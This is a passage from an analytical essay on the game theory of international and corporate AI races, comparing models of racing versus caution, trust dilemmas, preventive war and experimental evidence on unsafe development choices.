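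The argument is less decisive if disaster is much worse than defeat. If a disaster is worth −1,000 instead of 0, holding back is better even against a rival that is certain to race, with a value of −117 compared with −139 for racing. Three percentage points of extra risk then outweigh a 20-point better chance of winning. Someone making this argument therefore has to show that the rival will race, and also that either the country's own speed adds very little to the danger or defeat would be nearly as bad as disaster.

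The rival may not be so determined to race either. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if, and only if, its rival stops too. So the claim that the rival will race anyway is least reliable when the danger is greatest, provided the rival sees the danger. Some developers say they see it. Fudenberg and Koh cite remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

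Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race too. This seems a fair reply to people who treat the rival's plans as fixed, but it won't reassure a government with good evidence that its rival has already committed to racing.

### The rival is less careful

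A country might also hurry because it trusts itself to build AI safely and doesn't trust its rival. The chance of disaster then depends on who wins. If a is the chance that the country's own AI causes a disaster and b the chance that the rival's does, the formula becomes:

p[(1 − a)W + aX] + (1 − p)[(1 − b)L + bX]

In the second example, a rival's win was worth 80 and caution was slightly better. Racing becomes the better choice if the rival's AI would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while the country's own would have a 10 per cent chance with caution and 15 per cent if it races. Racing is then worth 77.6 and caution 73.2. Racing also lowers the total chance of disaster, from 22 to 20 per cent, because it makes the careless rival less likely to win.

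This argument is strong, and it doesn't require the rival to have bad intentions. Someone who would be happy with a safe Chinese win could still hurry to prevent an unsafe one. Carelessness may also make a rival faster. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole an American AI system and applied less caution than the United States, it could get through an intelligence explosion sooner.

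Racing reduces the carefulness that was supposed to justify it. If the country's own risk rises to 20 per cent instead of 15, and the rival responds by cutting corners until its risk reaches 50 per cent, racing is worth only 72 and caution is again the better choice. Every developer is also tempted to think it is the careful one. If two equally careful laboratories both believe this, both will hurry and become more dangerous.

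A government should therefore estimate b from how the rival tests and secures its systems, and be wary of inferring it from the rival's politics. A dictatorship may treat its citizens appallingly and still be careful about losing control of AI, because its rulers would lose power too.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Racing raises the risk by less than it seems to if a slowdown would also delay safety research. Bostrom gives the best version of this argument. Once researchers have a real AGI, he expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, because they can test the AGI directly and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow as tractable problems run out.

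Bostrom argues for reaching AGI quickly and then waiting before using it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, speeding up the first stage is worthwhile because it leaves time for a pause in the second. But a developer with a competitor close behind may reach AGI quickly and then not pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that speed also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI assistants could make up for this by doubling the pace of safety research, but only if the developer uses them for that rather than to make the next model stronger. Experience at OpenAI isn't encouraging. It disbanded the team working on the control of superintelligent AI in 2024 and, according to reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum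 cite, broke its promise to give that team's research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured.

Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous. These tests help only if the developer can stop when they find danger, and a developer that can't pause for even a month gains little from learning that it should pause for six. Technical research would not address some other dangers. Governments might fight a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI, or someone might use a perfectly obedient system to seize power. Avoiding these outcomes takes laws and agreements, which better models can't speed up very much.

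The argument is therefore a good reason to let safety researchers use the newest models and some reason to keep developing them, but a weak reason to release them quickly or skip tests.

### A lead buys time to slow down later

Aschenbrenner argues that a country should hurry now so that it can be careful at the most dangerous moment. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or switch much of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a healthy lead could give up part of that lead to do this. He believes the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could easily decide whether things go well, and that two months would leave no margin for safety.

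In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a similar strategy for companies. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. In one kind of equilibrium, the leading firm races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or the rival firm catches up. Bostrom also finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it can't turn into a permanent ban, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

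Suppose the country races early and then spends some of its lead on safety, which gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In the second example, this plan is worth 85.5 if the country carries it out, compared with 82.8 for caution and 81.6 for racing throughout. The country might fail to slow down when the time comes, but racing early is still better than caution if the chance of slowing down is above about 31 per cent.

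That condition is not demanding, but the plan also has to produce a big enough lead. A six-month stop would cut the American lead from about eight months to two, which Aschenbrenner considers useless. Hurrying would therefore have to lengthen the lead substantially, which won't happen if the rival also hurries or steals the results.

The country also has to recognise the dangerous moment and be willing to act on it. A government that refuses to delay a few weeks for testing now because its rival is too close will find it hard to accept a six-month delay later, when superintelligence is nearer and the rival may be even closer. The argument would be much more convincing if the government had already said what evidence would make it stop, and for how long.

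### The benefits come sooner

Speed also brings the benefits of AI sooner, whoever wins. Suppose caution delays a good outcome by two years, and each year of delay reduces its value by 3 per cent. In the first example, the value of caution falls from 68.4 to 64.4, and the break-even risk of racing rises from 22 to 27 per cent. In the second, the delay makes racing the better choice, with a value of 81.6 compared with 77.9 for caution.

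Bostrom's calculations for people alive today are the most favourable to speed, but even in these, waiting is often the better choice. If the initial risk that everyone dies is 20 per cent, the best delay under his basic formula depends on how fast safety research reduces that risk.

| Reduction in risk per year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 50% | About 2 years 7 months |
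| 90% | About 15 months |

If safety research is very slow, waiting barely improves safety, and people die in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In between, waiting two and a half years lowers the risk from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Bostrom reaches these figures without counting future generations. These delays are short by the standards of people who want to ban superintelligence, but a two-year delay would be an enormous concession in a race where the leader is eight months ahead.

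### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that people should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly when it offers more. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage they suffer is proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

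As time passes without a disaster, society can be more confident that the technology is safe. In one numerical example, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 per cent. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least harm, and to add the others as confidence grows.

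Acemoglu and Lensman then compare two rates of improvement for the new technology, assuming the old one improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

There are two reasons for this. A technology that improves faster can also do more damage if it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, more of the total benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it, while a disaster could still ruin everything that comes later. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the first year accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the total value of output that grows at 2.6 per cent a year, but only 0.2 per cent if output grows at 3.8 per cent.

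The result depends on several assumptions. The damage from a disaster must exceed what the technology produces. If it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Some of the damage must be irreversible, and people must be able to learn about the danger without using the technology widely. If they can learn only by using it, there is a case for early experiments, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society values a gamble at its average outcome, and that the technology's growth rate is below the discount rate. Growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year, which some people expect from advanced AI, would violate the last assumption unless it were brief.

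Two further assumptions limit what their result implies for an AI race. The model has no rivals, so nobody loses anything to a competitor by waiting. The technology also keeps improving at the same rate however few industries use it. The model therefore supports caution about putting AI into hospitals and power grids much more directly than it supports slowing research. A country that slowed its research would give up some of the improvement, and perhaps its lead.

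## Predicting how much safety competitors give up

A country deciding how careful to be with AI has to guess how careful its rival will be, and the rival has to do the same. A formula for a single decision-maker can't predict what the two will choose, because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Game theorists instead look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

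### A lead divided by enmity

Several models of an AI race build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

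Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. As long as disaster is the worst outcome, enmity is the prize divided by the stakes.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI would be safe. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if:

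s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less to it than the 0.3 it gets from losing, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would get from losing. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

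Again, multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change enmity, so it doesn't change the predicted safety. In the earlier examples with stakes of 1,100, enmity is about 0.05 for the country with a prize of 60 and about 0.91 for the country that fears permanent tyranny. A lead of 0.2 would be more than enough for complete safety if both sides had an enmity of 0.05, but the leader's safety would be only 0.22 if both had 0.91. Belief in superintelligence is therefore dangerous in this model when it convinces each side that losing would be nearly as bad as disaster.

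The actual percentages mean little. They depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. They also depend on measuring a lead against what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that gain, and nobody knows how to convert an eight-month lead into those units.

### More teams, more information and more luck

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

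| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger, because the best two are more likely to be close in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 4, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

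Reducing enmity lowers the risk more reliably. In the table, when enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for two teams that know everything drops from 42 to 23 per cent.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. A team that discovers a rival just behind it will cut corners, but a team that knows nothing can't tell whether doing so is worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Developers are much less ignorant now that a US government body publishes estimates of how many months apart competitors are.

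In their model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number m, called decisiveness, describes how reliably the better score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

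More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also affects whether knowing each other's capabilities makes states safer. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that keep them secret when m is below 6, and more risk when it is above 6. Below 6, states that discover a wide gap give up less safety, and this outweighs the extra danger from states that discover they are close.

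Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. People who think superintelligence will come from adding computing power to known methods should therefore expect a more decisive and more reckless race than people who think it needs an unknown breakthrough.

The main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the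 United States had also entered a world war in the meantime, which would have made any government hurry.

The missile example is about secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it still built more than 1,000 by 1965. A false belief that one is behind can start a race. But the main danger in that race was war, not losing control of a missile, so the example is weaker evidence about how much safety testing a government would skip.

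In both models, the follower is less careful than the leader, but normally only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each side then has less reason to be careful, since its precautions protect it from only part of the danger. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' tests matter equally, each chooses 55 per cent as much safety as it would if only the winner's tests mattered. The 55 per cent figure holds whenever safety was incomplete to begin with.

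A larger lead may not always reduce the risk. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same research says that a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A follower that is far behind may gamble out of desperation.

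### When a state would pause

In the Roussel model, each of two states either races or pauses. Each values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W and a disaster at −C. W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1, the winner takes everything.

| Situation | What each state prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both want to pause | Both pause |
| Trust | Each wants to pause if the other does, and race if the other does | Both pause or both race |
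| Preemption | Fear of the rival's advantage outweighs fear of disaster | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader wants to pause, but the follower sees a chance to overtake | Only the follower races |

Suppose two equally capable states each value a win at 1 (W = 1), racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, and uncertainty is 0.1, equivalent to a decisiveness of 10. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Racing alone is then worth about 0.69 − 0.12C, where C is the harm from a disaster, compared with 0.5 for pausing. The state should pause alongside its rival if the harm from a disaster is more than about 1.6 times the value of a win.

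Pausing alone is much harder to justify. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the overall risk of disaster only from 15 to about 12 per cent. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in a trust dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how far both thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more.

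| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty | C needed to pause with a pausing rival | C needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A government that expects superintelligence will probably raise its estimates of both W and C. If W rises from 0.7 to 1 and C rises from 1 to 1.4, the government becomes more worried about disaster but is no longer willing to pause. If C rises to 3 instead, it is still willing to pause.

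When one state has a lead, the two states should pause at different values of C. Suppose one is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the other could gain by racing. With W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the leader should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it would probably win anyway. The follower should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races, which improves the follower's chance of winning. Above 3.6, both should pause.

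These results are much more hopeful than those of *Racing to the Precipice*, where two equally capable teams with any enmity at all end up with no safety. The difference comes more from luck and the all-or-nothing choice than from letting disaster be worse than defeat, which Roussel and colleagues cite as a partial explanation. *Racing to the Precipice* already allows for that when enmity is below 1, and a C of 1.6 with W at 1 is the same as an enmity of about 0.39. With an all-or-nothing choice, a state can't be slightly less careful than its rival, so it has to weigh a large gain in speed against a large increase in danger.

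Real governments can give up safety a little at a time. If the same two states could choose any level of safety, they would choose complete safety only if C were at least 4, according to the formulas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. At 1.6, both would settle on a safety level of about 0.52. There would also be only one equilibrium, so the states couldn't escape a bad outcome just by trusting each other. A moratorium that forbids a clearly defined activity, such as training models above a certain size, is closer to the all-or-nothing case than a promise to be careful is.

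### Which dilemma is it?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, argues that an AI race is more likely to be a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. People who say a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. The post compares four payoffs for each side. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds alone wins unless there is a disaster, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning.

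Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100 and disaster −900.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Build while the rival holds back | 50 | −100 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| Hold back while the rival builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 50 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −45 rather than −140 if the rival builds. Yet both sides would prefer neither building to both building. At 20 per cent, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, so this is a trust dilemma, but a side should still build if it expects the other to.

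The change happens at the chance of disaster where building alone is worth as much as mutual restraint. That chance equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster, which here is 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10 per cent. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". That would be roughly right if disaster were no worse than winning is good, but few people who fear human extinction believe that. A reader of the post replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might think winning is about as good as disaster is bad.

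How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the 10 per cent threshold, but it does affect how much trust a side needs. At a 20 per cent risk, with losing valued at −100, a side should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that the other will. If losing were valued at −300, it would have to be about 62 per cent sure. At an 11 per cent risk, with losing back at −100, it would have to be 90 per cent sure. The post is right that an agreement can be in both sides' interests at fairly modest levels of risk, but near the threshold, a small suspicion that the other side won't hold back is enough to destroy it.

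Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find both dilemmas in a slightly different contest. Someone is certain to build AGI, and each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost of c for the danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if:

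(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.3, that gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If acceleration brings a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000, c is 10, so each country should accelerate whatever the other does. If the chance is 2 per cent, c is 20 and the countries are in a trust dilemma.

The prize matters in the RAND model but not in the post's threshold. When both sides hold back in the post, neither builds superintelligence, so neither can win the prize. Careful countries in the RAND model are still competing for AGI, and staying careful lowers each one's chance of winning. An agreement to develop AI slowly is therefore more vulnerable to rivalry than an agreement not to develop it at all, though a ban also gives up the benefits.

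### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which is that making disaster worse doesn't deter anyone. Two countries are close to deploying AGI worth V, and the one that deploys first takes everything. The AGI is safe with probability π, deployment costs I, and a disaster costs each country D. The payoffs are:

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

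Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and I is 10. Going first is worth −130 and going second −200, so a country that expects its rival to deploy should deploy first, even though both can expect to end up worse off. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the *suicide region*. It runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than going second, to 262.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right. If D is 10,000 instead, the bottom of the range stays at 12.5 and the top rises to about 2,500.

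The calculation is correct, but it compares only two of the possibilities. If neither country deploys, both get 0, which is better than −130. The suicide region is therefore a trust dilemma. Waiting leaves a country 130 better off than deploying if its rival also waits, and at most 70 worse off if its rival deploys. It should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 35 per cent. When D is 10,000, that threshold falls to 3.5 per cent. A worse disaster does help to deter deployment, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

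Tan defends that last assumption by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race, while he describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. But in both models, a country facing an accelerating rival should accelerate too. In the RAND model, this holds however large c is, because the country incurs c either way. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is reasonable to expect the rival to accelerate, which can't be settled with algebra.

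Tan also assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. In the Roussel model, a state that pauses while its rival races might still win safely, so a severe enough disaster can persuade it to pause alone. Predictions of how much safety competitors give up therefore depend heavily on how far the winner alone determines safety and whether a careful country can still win.

The prospect of a worse disaster clearly encourages haste in one case, when a country thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the chances at 80 per cent and 70 per cent, the advantage of going first in the example rises from 70 to 170, or to 1,070 if D, the cost of a disaster, is 10,000. Tan calls the extra amount a *saviour premium*.

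Sharing the benefits would reduce the pressure. If the loser received half the value of safe AGI, neither country would gain by going first. Tan calculates how large the loser's share must be to stop either country from deploying AGI before deployment is in their joint interest. In the example it is about 49 per cent, which would leave the winner with almost no advantage over the loser.

### Racing over many rounds

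A government can usually change its policy if it sees a rival speed up, which can make restraint easier. Abraham and colleagues consider a contest with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Both countries stay careful, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

With the earlier prize and odds but c equal to 5, accelerating in a single round gains a country 12 and loses it 5, so it should accelerate. Suppose instead that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and that AI brings no profits before then. A country that accelerates has an advantage for only one round before the other responds, which is worth 10 per cent of 12, or 1.2. It still expects to lose 5 from the danger, because both countries will now accelerate until AGI arrives, so restraint is better.

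The threat stops working if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is above about 42 per cent. Belief that superintelligence is imminent can therefore undermine restraint even if nobody changes their mind about the prize or the danger. A round lasts as long as it takes a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond, so faster detection lowers the chance that AGI arrives before the country responds. Profits made before AGI arrives can strengthen or weaken the agreement. If accelerated development earns much more in that period, companies and governments have another reason to break it.

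The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can also react to each other over time. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies raced, and by 5 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace is better for both if the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant risk of more than 5 per cent a year. But each company would gain more by racing alone than by racing together, so a danger above that threshold isn't enough to make them hold back. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which choices depend on current capabilities and safety. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is one.

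The same progression from preemption to trust to harmony appears in the Roussel model, which is based on quite different assumptions. This agreement makes the progression more believable than either model alone would. Faster safety research widens the range in which companies can keep pace and narrows the range in which they might race, but it never completely removes the racing equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. This result differs from the finding that information is dangerous because Fudenberg and Koh model a continuing contest, where teams can use information to punish anyone who cuts corners. The earlier finding applies to a contest decided by a single choice, where teams use information to judge whether they are close enough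 for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Tan expects both effects. Monitoring would calm the race while AGI was still far off, but a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other's progress. They end up doing so, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons and allowing pre-emptive strikes all make the contest less stable, but a risk of disaster that accumulates over time can create the conditions for cooperation.

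### How people behave

The models assume that decision-makers know the odds and choose the option with the best average result. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something close to this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending each round.

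The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. They had predicted that people would choose safety more often at 90 than at 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices.

Players responded more to each other's choices. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later. This pattern resembles a trust dilemma, in which each side's behaviour depends on what it expects from the other. It suggests that early signs of restraint could matter.

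The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development after both had played safe, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the analysis left out players' first choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment lacked the feature that makes restraint possible in most of the models, which is that one player can ruin both sides.

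Simulation games include more of the politics. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and as developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

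The session shows that informed people readily start racing and that they compete in ways the models leave out. The American players tried to slow the other side, which made war more likely, but they didn't make their own AI less safe. However, the organisers had designed the game around an AI race, and the moderator decided the outcome of each move. Players also know that nobody will die if they misjudge the risk, so a game like this is better for finding moves the models overlook than for estimating how often real governments would make them.

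### What the models leave out

These models treat each country as a single player with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real government has to manage competing companies and may care more about the next election than about the decades after it. Two governments could both prefer restraint and still fail to achieve it because companies within each country are racing each other.

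Most of the models also end when someone builds the decisive AI. If the loser can copy it cheaply, being second may be better than being first, because the winner has paid for the research and taken the risk. If the loser can go on to build its own AI, a careful winner doesn't end the danger. Abraham and colleagues add that haste could cause small accidents, and that the public reaction might slow the hasty country down. Racing would then reduce its chances of winning as well as safety.

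Another common assumption is that both sides agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, American opinion polls and international safety summits, but none of these shows that two rival governments hold the same estimate. In the post's example, one government puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The less worried government will build whatever its rival does. The more worried government would join a pause, but once it understands its rival's view it should build too, since its payoff is −180 if it builds and −260 if it holds back. Trust would not help, because the worried government is already right about what its rival will do. To get a pause, it would have to change its rival's estimate of the danger or its rival's payoffs.

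## Allowing for the rival's reaction

A country that is losing the race can try to stop the leader as well as speed up its own work. Katzke and Futerman make this the first step of their case against racing. They take two assumptions from their opponents, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. Anyone who wants to race because losing would be intolerable already believes something close to both.

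### From a decisive lead to a war

An advantage over a nuclear-armed country is decisive only if it takes away that country's ability to retaliate. So a country close to building superintelligence is close to being able to disarm its rivals, whatever it intends. By assumption, the rivals can't resist the system once it exists, so they have to act before then. This gives them a reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories with hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman add that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, since it seems less likely to bring full retaliation.

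People who want to win an AI race sometimes give the rival reasons to fear losing it. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so this is likely to worry officials in Moscow or Beijing.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would do, but then it isn't racing for it, and the main reason to hurry disappears. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that large would show up in its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Or the rival might think it still has a good chance of winning, which requires a very close race. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and use part of it for safety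 work, because a longer lead allows more of that work but also frightens the rival more.

A rival that can steal the leader's AI has less reason to bomb it, and China may already prefer theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. But the leader loses its lead if the theft succeeds, and stopping the theft restores the rival's motive to attack. Tight security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single strike would do more damage.

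The comparison between speed and caution should include the risk of war. In the first example of that comparison, racing carried a 15 per cent risk of disaster and would have remained the better choice up to a risk of about 22 per cent. If racing also brings a chance of a war as bad as disaster, caution becomes better once that chance exceeds roughly 9 per cent, or about 21 per cent for a country that considers defeat as bad as disaster.

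### What the rival sees, believes and can do

The argument works only if the rival notices the lead in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. It is public knowledge that America leads, and Anthropic has told investors that it expects AI to speed up its research, but it is far less clear how close any laboratory is to something decisive.

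Timing makes this worse. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But a sudden leap gives rivals the least warning. A rival may have to decide within weeks on poor evidence, and could easily fail to act in time or attack a project that would never have gained a decisive advantage.

The rival also has to be confident enough to risk a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it counts domination by the leader as a loss of 900 and a major war as a loss of 1,000, and that such a war leaves nobody dominant. The table shows how likely the rival must think domination is before an attack makes sense.

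| Chance that the attack stops the project | If the attack has a 10% chance of starting a major war | If it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 76% |
| 50% | 20% | 51% |
| 80% | 14% | 39% |

The sceptical country from the earlier examples would see only a 1 per cent chance of domination. That chance accounted for most of the prize's value, but it is far too small to justify an attack. A country's belief in superintelligence can therefore be strong enough to start a race without being strong enough to start a war. The case for attacking also depends on how bad losing would be. If the rival counted domination as a loss of 150, it shouldn't attack in the middle row even if it were certain to lose.

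There is some evidence that this kind of belief changes what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

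Finally, the rival must be able to stop the project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and the two leading countries in AI have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's activity that seems harmless, and cite a study of preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it.

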